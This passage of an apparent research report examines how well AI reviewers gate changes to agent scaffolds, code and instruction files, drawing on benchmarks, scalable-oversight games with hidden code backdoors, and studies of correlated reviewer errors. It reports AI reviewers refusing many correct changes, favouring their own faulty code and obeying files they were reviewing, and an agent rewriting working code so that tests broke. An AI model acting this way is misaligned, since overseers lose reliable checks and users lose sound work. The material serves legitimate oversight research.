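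CRBugBench also supports this, since bugs visible in the diff had an odds ratio of 2.621. Yang and colleagues recommend splitting unrelated changes, which a gate could enforce. The support agent's proposal combined a prompt edit, a new tool and a new retry loop, and the gate could have required a separate diff for each. Splitting would not make the refund code easier to find, but it would give the reviewer less to read in each diff.

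Human reviewers did better than the agents on maintainability, meaning faults that make code harder to understand or alter later (odds ratio 2.702), but worse on severe bugs (0.450) and reliability (0.591). The paper estimates that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. That figure depends on the benchmark's design, in which people had caught exactly half of the bugs and the model catches 64.2% of the other half. People seem to catch close to half of the bugs in these projects in practice too, but a team with less careful human review would catch a smaller share with the combination.

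### A refusal has to name the fault

When a reviewer refuses a change, the agent that wrote it acts on the reason the reviewer gives. If that reason is wrong, the agent will fix something else and resubmit the change with the original fault still in it. The next review may then find nothing wrong.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, measured how often AI reviewers block faulty changes to ordinary code for the wrong reason. They assembled 89 pull requests with a vulnerability and 50 repaired ones, and wrote down in advance what each vulnerability was and which code proved it. They compared PRGuard, a reviewer they designed, with CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial one. Of the 31 faulty pull requests that both reviewed, CodeRabbit blocked 24 but named the actual vulnerability in only 16 of those, so a third of its refusals gave the wrong reason.

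One of those changes let a user resume a saved run of a program by supplying its identifier. Older code that the change did not touch looked up the run without checking that it belonged to the user's project, so anyone with the identifier could open another project's data. CodeRabbit blocked the change, but for an unrelated problem with how a secret appeared on screen, and fixing that problem would have left the data exposed.

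PRGuard, running on the model DeepSeek v4-pro, blocked 22 of the 31 changes and named the vulnerability in 22. This is weak evidence that PRGuard is the better reviewer, because PRGuard itself, running on another model, had found 12 of the 31 vulnerabilities in an earlier search. On the remaining 19, each reviewer named 12. The comparison is good evidence that reviewers often block a change without correctly diagnosing its fault, or diagnose the fault without blocking the change.

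CodeRabbit named 16 of the 24 vulnerabilities that a reviewer could establish from the changed files, but none of the seven that required code from elsewhere. Many of the hard cases involve a missing check. The diff doesn't show that anything is missing, so the reviewer has to learn that the check is needed from other code, such as a similar function that has it.

PRGuard gives the reviewing model code from outside the diff. Before any model assesses the change, a conventional program collects the functions that call the changed code, the functions it calls, and similar code elsewhere in the repository. A model then describes what the change does, PRGuard uses that description to search for more related code, and the model proposes specific vulnerabilities. A separate call to the model checks each proposal against the collected code, and a fixed rule blocks the change if any proposal is confirmed.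 On 12 pull requests that lacked a necessary check, PRGuard blocked at most one when it had only the diff. With the full procedure, it blocked six using GPT-5.5 and five using DeepSeek. Chen and colleagues changed several things between these two versions, so the extra code may not explain the whole gain.

In a small trial, access to the whole repository was not enough by itself for a general coding agent to identify the fault in a change. The decisive evidence was in similar code with no direct link to the change. The agent blocked the change in four of six runs but never named the fault.

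Chen and colleagues also measured false alarms, which neither of the larger benchmarks does. PRGuard blocked five of the 50 repaired pull requests (10%) when using GPT-5.5 and four (8%) when using DeepSeek. It detected 68% and 78%, respectively, of 63 faulty pull requests, excluding the 12 it had discovered itself. More than half of those 63 visibly removed an existing protection, so the detection rates are probably higher than they would be on a typical mix of faulty pull requests.

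### What reading leaves open

AI reviewers usually have tools for running code, but they rarely use them. In CRBugBench, reading and searching made up about 75% of the agents' steps, and running code made up 8%. Opus 5 found some bugs that no other agent did, a few of them by running code. When it reviewed a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, it ran the new code on archived web pages and discovered that the code got an identifier from livestream pages in only two of nine tests.

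Reading a change can also lead a reviewer to trust the author's claims about it. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the pull request description both described what a condition was meant to do. The condition did something else, but every model approved the change. A test of the condition could have exposed the error without the reviewer having to judge the author's claims.

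Running a change can also miss faults. One Firefox change in SecPRBench allowed two parts of the browser to use the same data at the same time. The researchers ran the relevant browser code, but their error detector reported nothing. They found the missing protection by comparing the source code with the later repair. A test reveals a fault only if it creates the conditions that trigger the fault, while a careful reader can sometimes see that those conditions are possible.

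Unlike the effect of a change to ordinary code, the effect of a change to a scaffold depends on how a language model responds. A reviewer can confirm from the code that the support agent's retry loop stops after five attempts, but has to run the agent to find out whether the model, after reading five error messages in a row, will start telling customers that their orders don't exist.

### Replaying old cases

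*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* is direct evidence on this point. Its agents modify themselves by writing standing rules for their own future behaviour, in plain text instead of code. The study assumes that the agents are not trying to get around the gate.

Software outside the agent scores each session on measures such as task completion and correct use of tools, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the scores stall or drop and a specific error confirms the problem, the software saves the session as a case. The agent reads about the failure and writes a rule to prevent it. The gate then replays up to three saved failures of the same type with the new rule in force, and up to two protected cases, which are saved sessions with some scores worth preserving. It admits the rule if both of these conditions hold:

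- Δ(target, s) ≥ 0.05 for at least one failure case s
- Δ(j, s) > −0.05 for every replayed case s and every measure j

Here Δ is the score with the new rule minus the score when the software saved the case. The target is the measure the rule is meant to improve. The second condition takes priority, so a large improvement on the original failure cannot make up for damage elsewhere.

Of the 383 rules the gate rejected after replay, 211 failed this second condition. One of them lowered the task-completion score by 0.60. The gate admitted about 420 other rules after replay, so roughly a quarter of all the rules it decided on this way helped with one problem but harmed something else. No reviewer read the rules in this study, so how many of the 211 a reader would have caught is unknown. Some of these rejections may also be false alarms, because agents vary from run to run and nobody checked whether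 a second replay would give the same verdict.

The replays covered very little of what the agents did. The gate did not choose protected cases for their relevance to the new rule. Every saved case came from a session in which something had gone wrong, and the protected behaviour was whatever had gone right in that session. When replay was impossible, the gate only checked whether the original failure returned in the next three sessions, which cannot reveal damage to other behaviour. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it had to use this weaker check for all 70 rules, and it admitted all of them.

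Rules that pass when checked one at a time can still do harm together. The study tracked five combinations of model and benchmark over a run. In one, GPT-5.6 Luna carried out tasks in simulated apps. The self-modifying agent started 0.017 ahead of an unmodified copy on task completion and finished 0.016 behind, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have crowded out other information or contradicted each other, but the data don't show which.

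A separate check replayed saved cases against the whole set of rules, but it was poorly suited to catching this decline because it looked for drops of at least 0.05 on individual cases, and the decline was smaller and spread over many tasks. Only one of the other four combinations trended downward, on just ten tasks, so the study does not show that such declines are typical. They are a known risk, though, since HarnessX collapsed similarly after a series of edits that each passed its test.

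Across 16 comparisons, the agents that could write rules always scored higher than the unmodified ones, but only two of the differences were clearly larger than chance would explain. The study did not test a version that accepted every rule, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the gate. The full system cost 1.72 times as much to run and took about 1.7 to 7 times as long.

### What a diff reader can be expected to find

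In a scaffold's code, a good AI reviewer should find most faults that are visible in the changed lines, such as a deleted safety check. PRGuard identified the vulnerability in all 37 pull requests that removed an existing protection, with both models. But with GPT-5.5 it blocked only 26 of them, so a gate also needs a strict rule about which findings block a change.

Overall detection rates measured on ordinary code are probably higher than reviewers would achieve on scaffolds. The agents in SecPRBench did best on memory errors, finding 73.1% on average, but these rarely occur in languages such as Python that manage memory automatically. Logic errors are closer to what goes wrong in a scaffold. The agents found 51.5% of those on average, and the four best models found between 62% and 70%.

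Reviewers are less certain to find faults that depend on unchanged code. The support agent's duplicate refunds are an example, because the retry loop is in the diff and the refund code is in another file. A reviewer might well object to the loop for the wrong reason, such as the delay for customers. The agent would then shorten the wait between attempts and leave the duplicate payments in place. A reviewer would be more likely to identify the real fault if given the refund code along with the diff, or if asked to state exactly how the failure happens.

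A reviewer who only reads the diff should not be expected to predict how the model will behave with the new scaffold, or how a change will interact with dozens of earlier ones. Finding out requires running the agent before the change takes effect, on tasks that include ones it already does well, and testing the whole accumulated scaffold as well as the latest edit.

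## What is lost when the reviewer is weaker than the author?

A less capable reviewer may be easier to trust, but it is worse at reading code. To refuse the support agent's retry loop for the right reason, a reviewer has to notice the new loop, open the refund code, see that a refund can time out after the payment has gone through, and realize that a retry could then pay it again. A reviewer that got each of these four steps right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would find the fault 66% of the time. At 80% per step, that falls to 41%.

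The experiments below used ordinary code, games and exam questions. None had a weaker model decide on an agent's changes to its own scaffold, so they are indirect evidence about how much less effective review is when the reviewer is weaker than the author.

### Oversight across a capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight fares when the overseen model is stronger than its overseer. They had language models play games in which one model tries to get something past another, and converted the results into Elo ratings, which chess players use. An overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

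p = 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning if its rating equals its opponent's, and about a 9% chance if its rating is 400 points lower. Each model has a separate rating for each role in each game. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the model's general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. The comparison shows how much a model's rating in a particular role changes as its general ability increases.

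The game closest to code review is Backdoor Code, in which an author model hides a harmful behaviour in a short program and a reviewer model has to flag it. General ability helped the author much more than it helped the reviewer, because stronger authors were more likely to produce a program that worked. Once a backdoor worked, the author's ability made no difference to whether the reviewer caught it.

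These games are mildly encouraging for weak reviewers. Even against the weakest reviewers, the strongest authors did not clearly succeed more than half the time, and a reviewer's ability had little effect. But Engels and colleagues note that the backdoors were often obvious to people and were simpler than real attacks, which can span several files.

They also used the fitted ratings to estimate how oversight would work in stages, where a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then becomes the next checker. Across a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 51.7% for Debate, in which the overseer judges an argument between two models. The 10.0% is projected from a fitted line and is far worse than the weakest reviewers' results in the games themselves. The difference between the two tasks is probably more reliable than either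 number. It suggests that the same gap in general ability can weaken oversight severely in one task and only modestly in another, so operators would have to test a reviewer on the kind of change it will review.

### Ten models reviewing one another's code

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ran a much larger experiment on code review. They first gave ten coding agents sequences of 20 programming requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request built on the code the agent had left after the previous one. Hidden tests from the projects' own developers determined whether each submission was correct.

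From these runs they took 109 wrong implementations by each of the ten models, counting an implementation as wrong if it failed the tests for its request or broke something that had worked before. They paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model, from another attempt. Each model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations. The pairing makes the test harder, because a reviewer can't do well by recognising difficult requests or error-prone authors.

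Each reviewer worked in a fresh copy of the environment, where it could write and run tests, and had to accept the code, reject it or abstain. It had up to 60 model calls and 90 minutes. It had no access to the author's identity or the hidden tests.

Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, is a convenient summary of such results. A perfect reviewer has a J of 1. A reviewer that accepts everything, refuses everything or flips a coin has a J of 0. J therefore measures how well a reviewer separates faulty changes from sound ones, regardless of how strict it is.

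The table lists the reviewers by the share of the 20-request sequences they completed as authors, a rough measure of coding ability.

| Reviewer | Sequences completed as author | Wrong code accepted | Correct code refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |
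| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 |
| GPT-6.1 sol | 50.3% | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 45.2% | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |

Seven of the reviewers were lenient and accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The three OpenAI models were strict and refused between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra refused more than twice as many wrong implementations as Opus 5.5, but it refused correct ones almost as often, so its refusals were hardly any help in telling the two apart.

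Opus 5.5 had the highest J, at 0.15. Given 100 wrong implementations and 100 correct ones, it would refuse about 23 of the wrong ones and 8 of the correct ones. It accepted the correct implementation and rejected the wrong one in 18.8% of pairs, and no other reviewer did so in more than 12.9%. Cuadron and Gupta's calculation of J penalizes reviewers for reviews that end without a decision, which is why GLM-5.3-Flash scores slightly below zero.

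These results look much worse than Opus 5.5's 74% on SecPRBench, but that benchmark did not penalize a reviewer for also flagging sound code. In these tests, the reviewer had to give a single verdict, as it would when deciding whether a change takes effect. The faults were also different, since Cuadron and Gupta's agents had submitted this code as finished, usually after running their own tests, and had probably already fixed the easiest mistakes.

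The reviewers' main disadvantage was having no reliable statement of what the code should do in every case. They tried to make up for this with tests, which ran and exercised the code in 94–98% of reviews. This barely helped, because a model that misreads a requirement will write a test with the same misreading. Even Opus 5.5's tests rejected the wrong implementation and passed the correct one in only 12.8% of pairs.

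The experiment also defines correctness narrowly, as passing the hidden tests. A strict reviewer may have rejected some code for real weaknesses that those tests didn't cover, and the table would count those rejections as false alarms. This could account for part of the 41–58%, but it wouldn't explain why the same reviewers accepted so much code that failed.

### Do stronger reviewers do better?

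The two best authors were also the two best reviewers. Opus 5.5 was clearly ahead of Opus 5, which was ahead of most of the others. Among the other models, coding ability was a poor predictor of reviewing ability. Opus 4.8 completed the fewest sequences, yet its J was no worse than GPT-6 Astra's, which completed many more.

An operator who replaced Opus 5.5 with one of the weaker models would therefore lose most of the reviewer's ability to tell correct code from incorrect code, though that ability was already small. Using a reviewer as strong as the author would not solve the problem, since Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations. The reviewers' averages cover code by all ten authors, some stronger and some weaker than the reviewer, so they do not isolate the effect of a capability gap.

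In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) studied reviewers that were stronger than the model that wrote the code. They searched 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code from real conversations between developers and ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at the time. They confirmed 56 vulnerabilities using automatic scanners and manual checks, 25 in code the users had supplied and 31 in code the model had written. Three later models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, each found between 44 and 46 of the 56. In an earlier round, the older GPT-4o had found 18 of 32.

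Newer reviewers did better, but the rate of about 80% is probably too high, because the study included only vulnerabilities in files that a scanner had flagged. The totals also combine human-written and AI-written code, so they don't show whether models review one more accurately than the other. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, the researchers' account for general readers, describes a false alarm in which the models reported several kinds of vulnerability in a file with a single harmless line, which wrote a message to an error log.

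### When most changes are sound

Youden's J does not depend on how common faulty changes are. Half the items in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment were wrong, but very few of the changes that reach a review gate may be harmful. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes, of which 10 are harmful, and the reviewer detects 70% of the harmful changes and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones. The reviewer's J is 0.5, more than three times the best in the experiment.

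| | Stopped | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Sound changes | 198 | 792 | 990 |
| All changes | 205 | 795 | 1,000 |

The reviewer stops 205 changes, and only 7 of them, or about 3.4%, are harmful. In general, if π is the share of proposals that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of stopped changes that are harmful is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

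When harmful changes are this rare, the share of stopped changes that are actually harmful depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Raising detection to 100% would increase that share from 3.4% to only 4.8%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 5% would increase it to 12.4%, because the reviewer would stop about 50 sound changes instead of 198.

At the rates measured in the experiment, Opus 5.5 would stop about 2 of the 10 harmful changes and about 77 sound ones, while GPT-6 Astra would stop about 6 harmful changes and about 578 sound ones. The rates could be quite different for deliberate sabotage and faults in prompts, but the calculation shows why a reviewer that cannot tell good changes from bad is not much use, whether it is lenient or strict.

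False alarms can also damage an agent's work if it responds by changing correct code. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with two models by rejecting correct submissions at random, and about 98% of the needless repairs left the code working. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the share of completed projects by at most 2 percentage points. Rejecting half of them, which is about the rate at which the strict reviewers refused correct code, cancelled most of the benefit of telling the agents about their real failures.

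Harmful changes that get through review can do damage beyond their own effects. In the same benchmark, agents were on average 18 percentage points more likely to fail a request if they had made a mistake on the previous one and nobody had pointed it out. Part of the increase arose because the later requests happened to be harder. But when models attempted the same requests starting from the developers' correct code, they failed 9 to 19 points less often. These agents were building ordinary programs, but a self-modifying agent also builds each change on the last one.

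### When two reviewers miss the same fault

An obvious response to a weak reviewer is to add another. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of harmful changes, and either can stop a change. The chance that a harmful change gets past both is

P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose reviewers A and B each miss 30% of flaws. If their errors are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of flaws get past both. If B misses everything that A misses, 30% get past both, the same as with one reviewer. If B misses two thirds of what A misses, 20% get past both.

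Researchers can estimate how far two reviewers are from independence by comparing how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure of this kind:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. Two independent reviewers who each catch 70% of harmful changes would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. If instead both miss the same 20%, each misses another 10% alone, and both catch the remaining 60%. They then agree on 80%, so k = (0.80 − 0.58)/0.42 ≈ 0.52, about halfway between independence and identical errors. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

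They then applied their version to 130 models on multiple-choice questions. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. In another test, nine models judged answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate.

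Exam questions are very different from diffs, and the models tested are now old, but evidence from code shows a similar pattern. In SecPRBench, far more vulnerabilities were missed by all eight reviewers than would be expected if their errors were independent. Cuadron and Gupta found a similar overlap among models acting as authors. When two models both failed somewhere in the same sequence of requests, they first failed at the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with 5.4% if the positions had been independent. Some requests are harder than others, which would produce overlap even between very different models. The cause makes little difference to a review gate, because a fault that is hard for every reviewer to find will get past all of them.

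A weaker reviewer may catch a few mistakes that a reviewer closer to the author in ability would share. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, and found that the weaker models sometimes correctly answered questions that the stronger ones got wrong even after training on the correct solutions. But a weaker reviewer will also make more mistakes of its own, and the study does not show which effect would be larger in code review.

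Adding a reviewer also adds false alarms. If two reviewers each stop 20% of sound changes independently, together they stop 36%. If their misses are also independent, their combined detection rate rises to 91%, and J (the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate) rises slightly, from 0.50 to 0.55. If they jointly miss 20% of harmful changes while their false alarms remain independent, J falls to 0.44. Operators might still accept this to catch one more harmful change in ten, but in the example of 1,000 changes they would stop 356 sound changes instead of 198.

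### Ways to strengthen a weak reviewer

Choosing a reviewer from a different model family should reduce shared errors, and it avoids the most obvious bias, which is leniency toward the reviewer's own code. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the three OpenAI reviewers accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37–52% of other models', even though nobody had told them who wrote the code. They also rejected only 14–34% of their own correct code, compared with 45–61% of other models'. They were more lenient with their own code, but no better or worse at judging it than at judging other models' code. Changing the family is worth doing because it takes little effort, but it cannot make up for a reviewer's lack of understanding.

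Several narrow reviewers could suit weaker models better than one general reviewer. One might check only whether a diff removes a safeguard, and another only whether the changed code can repeat an action that has effects outside the system. The second would have a good chance of catching the support agent's duplicate refunds, because its instructions would direct it to the refund code. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that many researchers have improved a strong model in some respect with feedback from small, specialised verifiers. That is encouraging, but improving a model's answers is easier than reliably stopping its bad ones. Narrow reviewers will also miss any fault that none of their instructions cover, and their false alarms add up. Five reviewers that each stop 5% of sound changes will together stop about 23% if their errors are independent.

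The CRBugBench results suggest that smaller diffs may help, but size was probably not the main obstacle for Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers. The developers' own solutions to the benchmark requests changed a median of 73 lines in 3 files, which is already fairly small. Splitting a change into smaller diffs would do little for a reviewer that has misunderstood what the code is supposed to do.

Requiring evidence is more promising, because checking evidence often takes less skill than finding a fault. The evidence has to come from somewhere other than the author, since Cuadron and Gupta found that the agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. A reviewer's tests need checking too. In a separate experiment, four models wrote tests from a description of the required behaviour, and the developers' correct code passed only 30–56% of their test suites. A gate that rejected a change whenever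 a test failed would refuse many sound changes. It could discard some bad tests by also running them on the live version, because a test of existing behaviour that fails there does not show that the new change broke anything.

Good evidence also helps the author fix a rejected change. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that their work had failed, the agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes in one round. When told which test had failed, they repaired between a quarter and a half.

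For the support agent, the gate could simulate a refund that times out after the payment has gone through, and record every payment that follows. Even a weak reviewer can see that five payments for one refund is wrong. But someone has to think of that simulation before the agent proposes the change, and a weak reviewer is unlikely to.

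## Can changes to prompts and instruction files be reviewed?

The support agent's proposal also edits its prompt, deleting the instruction to ask for an order number first. A simulation can expose the duplicate refunds, but it cannot show whether the agent should ask for an order number. If the instruction only served to find the order, the new tool replaces it. But it may also have kept strangers from asking about other people's orders, in which case deleting it would be a serious mistake.

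Prose instructions lack most of the automatic checks that code gets. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of its language, and a test fails when a function returns the wrong answer, but a prompt that gives the wrong refund limit loads without an error. To check a prose rule, a test oracle (anything that can decide whether a result is correct) would have to decide whether the rule is true, still current and needed by the agent.

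Most of the evidence on reviewing changes to an agent's instructions comes from instruction files in ordinary software projects. These text files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, give a coding agent standing instructions. They serve much the same purpose as a system prompt, which contains an operator's instructions to a model. The evidence is indirect because people write most instruction files, but agents edit them too. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found changes to AGENTS.md in 692 of 33,097 pull requests by coding agents, and to CLAUDE.md in 362.

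A wrong rule in an instruction file can do damage even when the agent can see that it is wrong. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects whose instruction files required one convention while the existing code used another. Two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol, added a feature to each project. They followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs and still followed the file most of the time. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

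### How often anyone reviews these changes

The main study of how people and AI reviewers handle instruction files is *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026). Its dataset has 2,870 pull requests that changed an instruction file, from 2,246 repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars (a measure of popularity).

About a third of the pull requests, 963, had explicit evidence of AI involvement, such as a generated signature, an agent's account or the author's admission. The true share is probably higher, since some people use AI without mentioning it. In 1,979 pull requests (69.0%), the instruction file was part of a larger change, with a median of four other files. 67.1% of the pull requests only added instructions, usually by creating a new file, so the reviewer often had no earlier version to compare against.

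Of the 2,870 pull requests, 721 had no comment from a human or AI reviewer. Another 949 had comments on other parts of the change but none on the instruction file. Reviewers commented on the file in the remaining 1,200, but raised a concern about it in only 792. Yang and colleagues report that 71.9% of the changes received no substantive review, although these counts give 72.4%. Of the comments on the file, 18.9% of those from people were bare approvals, and 39.5% of those from AI reviewers only summarised the change.

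These figures may overstate the neglect in one way, because a person can read a file carefully, find nothing wrong and leave no comment. They probably understate it in another, because the sample includes only pull requests with at least one comment from someone other than the pull request's author.

### What people and AI reviewers raise

Yang and colleagues sorted the concerns into 16 types. The sorters did not know whether a person or an AI had written each comment. Each percentage in the table is a share of all the comments on instruction files from either people (2,687) or AI reviewers (2,042).

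| Group | Concern | What the reviewer asks | People | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Structure and formatting | Are the spelling and layout right? | 2.8% | 19.0% |
| Correctness | Executability | Will the commands, paths and links work? | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Correctness | Consistency | Does the text agree with other rules and files? | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Correctness | Factual accuracy | Is it true of this project? | 7.8% | 2.5% |
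| Correctness | Staleness | Was it true once, but not now? | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Correctness | Fabrication | Does it mention things that never existed? | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Coverage | Conciseness | Is it too long or repetitive? | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Coverage | Specificity | Is it precise enough to act on? | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Coverage | Completeness | Is something missing? | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| Efficacy | Discoverability | Will the agent load it when needed? | 3.2% | 2.5% |
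| Efficacy | Wrong mechanism | Should an automatic check do this instead? | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Efficacy | Security | Could it lead to unsafe behaviour? | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Warrant | Scope and placement | Does it belong in another file? | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Warrant | Audience | Is it meant for people, not the agent? | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Warrant | Triviality | Does it tell the agent anything useful? | 5.6% | 0.4% |
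| Warrant | Overreach | Should this rule exist at all? | 3.9% | 0.2% |

AI reviewers commented most on points that someone can check by reading the text or another file. One flagged a link to a project's AGENTS.md that had the wrong capitalization. Another flagged a Node.js version in the instructions that differed from the one in the project's settings.

People more often drew on knowledge of the project. A reviewer at PrivateBin, a program for sharing encrypted text, pointed out that the instructions described a folder the repository had never contained. At Decidim, a platform for citizen participation, a reviewer said a problem described in the file should no longer occur after a change of tools. A reviewer at Quarkus, a software framework, asked whether the team wanted AI to use a certain feature at all. Some security concerns were about overly broad permissions, such as one that would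 have let an agent read a file of secrets.

Completeness accounts for much of the difference. People raised it in about a quarter of their comments, for instance when a rule for writing security tests didn't require a list of what each test needs to run. A change's author and the reviewing model may both miss such a gap because the diff doesn't show what is missing.

The comments may leave out problems that reviewers noticed. For example, a person may not mention a spelling mistake because an AI reviewer has already flagged it. Both a person and an AI reviewed the instruction file in 139 of the pull requests with signs of AI authorship, and in 109 of those the person raised something the AI had missed. There is no matching figure for how often the AI raised something the person had missed.

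### The recovery benchmark

To test AI reviewers' ability more directly, Yang and colleagues measured how many of the concerns people had raised the AI reviewers would also raise on their own. They first checked each human concern by looking at whether the author acted on it, how others replied and whether the claim was true. Only 25 of 1,987 were mistaken. They then restored 446 of the pull requests, containing 1,912 of the checked concerns, to their state at the time of review.

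Codex with GPT-5.5, OpenCode with DeepSeek v4-pro, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 each reviewed every pull request once, using their built-in review commands. Each had the full repository and the author's title and description, but no access to the web or to later history.

Two people then compared each AI review with the concerns humans had raised. They counted a concern as recovered only if they could quote a passage from the AI review that raised the same concern in the same direction. The passage could use different wording or propose a different remedy, but a neutral description of the text in question did not count.

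| Product | Concerns recovered | Share of 1,912 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 75 | 3.9% |
| Claude Code | 62 | 3.2% |
| Codex | 25 | 1.3% |
| All three together | 132 | 6.9% |

In 347 of the 446 pull requests, no product identified any of the concerns that people had raised. Some reviews also praised the faults that people had found. For example, in a change to Microsoft's Azure software for the Go language, the file referred to an old folder that did not exist. A person had objected to this, but OpenCode listed the folder structure as one of the file's strengths.

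### Are AI reviewers structurally blind?

Yang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers are "structurally blind" to concerns that need human judgement, and that this limit comes from the task rather than from any one model. Their results show that the products they tested, used in this way, did very badly, but are weaker evidence about the cause.

The products missed nearly all the concerns, whether or not they needed judgement, so weak judgement can't be the main reason for the misses. OpenCode, the best of them, recovered 2 of the 76 formatting concerns (2.6%), hardly better than its 2.2% in the warrant group. The other two recovered none, although formatting is what AI reviewers raise most often in practice. OpenCode and Claude Code each recovered 5 of the 98 overreach concerns (5.1%), a better rate than for formatting. The highest rates, for concerns such as staleness and broken commands,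 were only about 7%.

Cursory reviewing explains part of this. Nearly a third of Codex's reviews (141 of 446) were under 600 characters, and Yang and colleagues describe these as single-sentence dismissals that never engage with the instructions. The researchers also used each product's general review command rather than a prompt about the particular faults of instruction files. A reviewer required to check whether each rule is true, needed and current might do much better.

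The three products also recovered mostly different concerns, with only three in common. If there were a fixed limit on what AI can detect, we would expect more overlap. Each product was run only once, so further runs would probably have recovered more concerns.

Newer models may also do better, since none of the three models is among its developer's newest. On CRBugBench, the benchmark of bugs in ordinary code, Claude Opus 5 found far more of the bugs than a model about five months older. It is unknown whether models have improved at a similar rate at reviewing instruction files.

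Human comments are also an imperfect standard. For *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 code-review comments into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise, and each pair of experts agreed on only 48% to 75% of the comments. If experts disagree this much about which comments are worth making, a second person reviewing the same instruction files would probably also miss many of the 1,912 concerns. Yang and colleagues did not measure how many, so a competent person's score is unknown.

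The benchmark also doesn't count valid concerns that no person raised, so a model that matches few human comments may still make useful ones. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) compared people with an older model, ChatGPT-4 Turbo, on ordinary code. The model matched only 10% of the human suggestions, but about 40% of a sample of its other comments were meaningful.

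Even so, the gap between instruction files and code is large. In the test of OpenCodeReview, Claude Code found about nine times as large a share of the experts' comments on ordinary code. It ran on a stronger model there, and the two studies matched comments differently, but those differences probably don't explain the whole gap. The products also missed concerns that weren't trivial. Authors acted on 71% of the concerns that every product missed and 55% of those that at least one product found. Both percentages are probably too high, because authors' responses helped determine which concerns counted as valid, but the products clearly weren't picking out the concerns that mattered most.

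A more serious limitation for a review gate is that the study tested whether the products recovered comments, not whether they stopped harmful edits. The products did not have to accept or refuse anything, nobody planted harmful edits, and the study did not measure false alarms. About a third of the 1,912 concerns were about something missing, which is seldom a reason for a gate to refuse an edit. The 38 security concerns come closest to what a gate has to stop. No product recovered more than one of them, and the three together recovered at most two. Thirty-eight cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the result gives operators no reason to rely on such a reviewer alone.

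One of the study's examples also shows how hard it is to judge whether a rule is current. A person had confirmed that an instruction file was right to call Java 21 the latest long-term-support release, meaning a version that its maintainers will support for several years. Codex and Claude Code both said that the latest was Java 25. *Java 25 / JDK 25* (Reinhold, 2025) announced that version's general availability on 16 September 2025, and Microsoft (2025) described it as the newest long-term-support release. Yang and colleagues nonetheless present the answer as two models inventing the same version. If the person commented before Java 25 came out, both the comment and the models' answer were right when given.

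### When the reviewer obeys the file

A coding agent that reviews an instruction file may also load that file as its own instructions. Yang and colleagues report that in several cases a reviewer obeyed the rules it was supposed to assess. They give no count, so it is unclear how much this contributed to the low scores.

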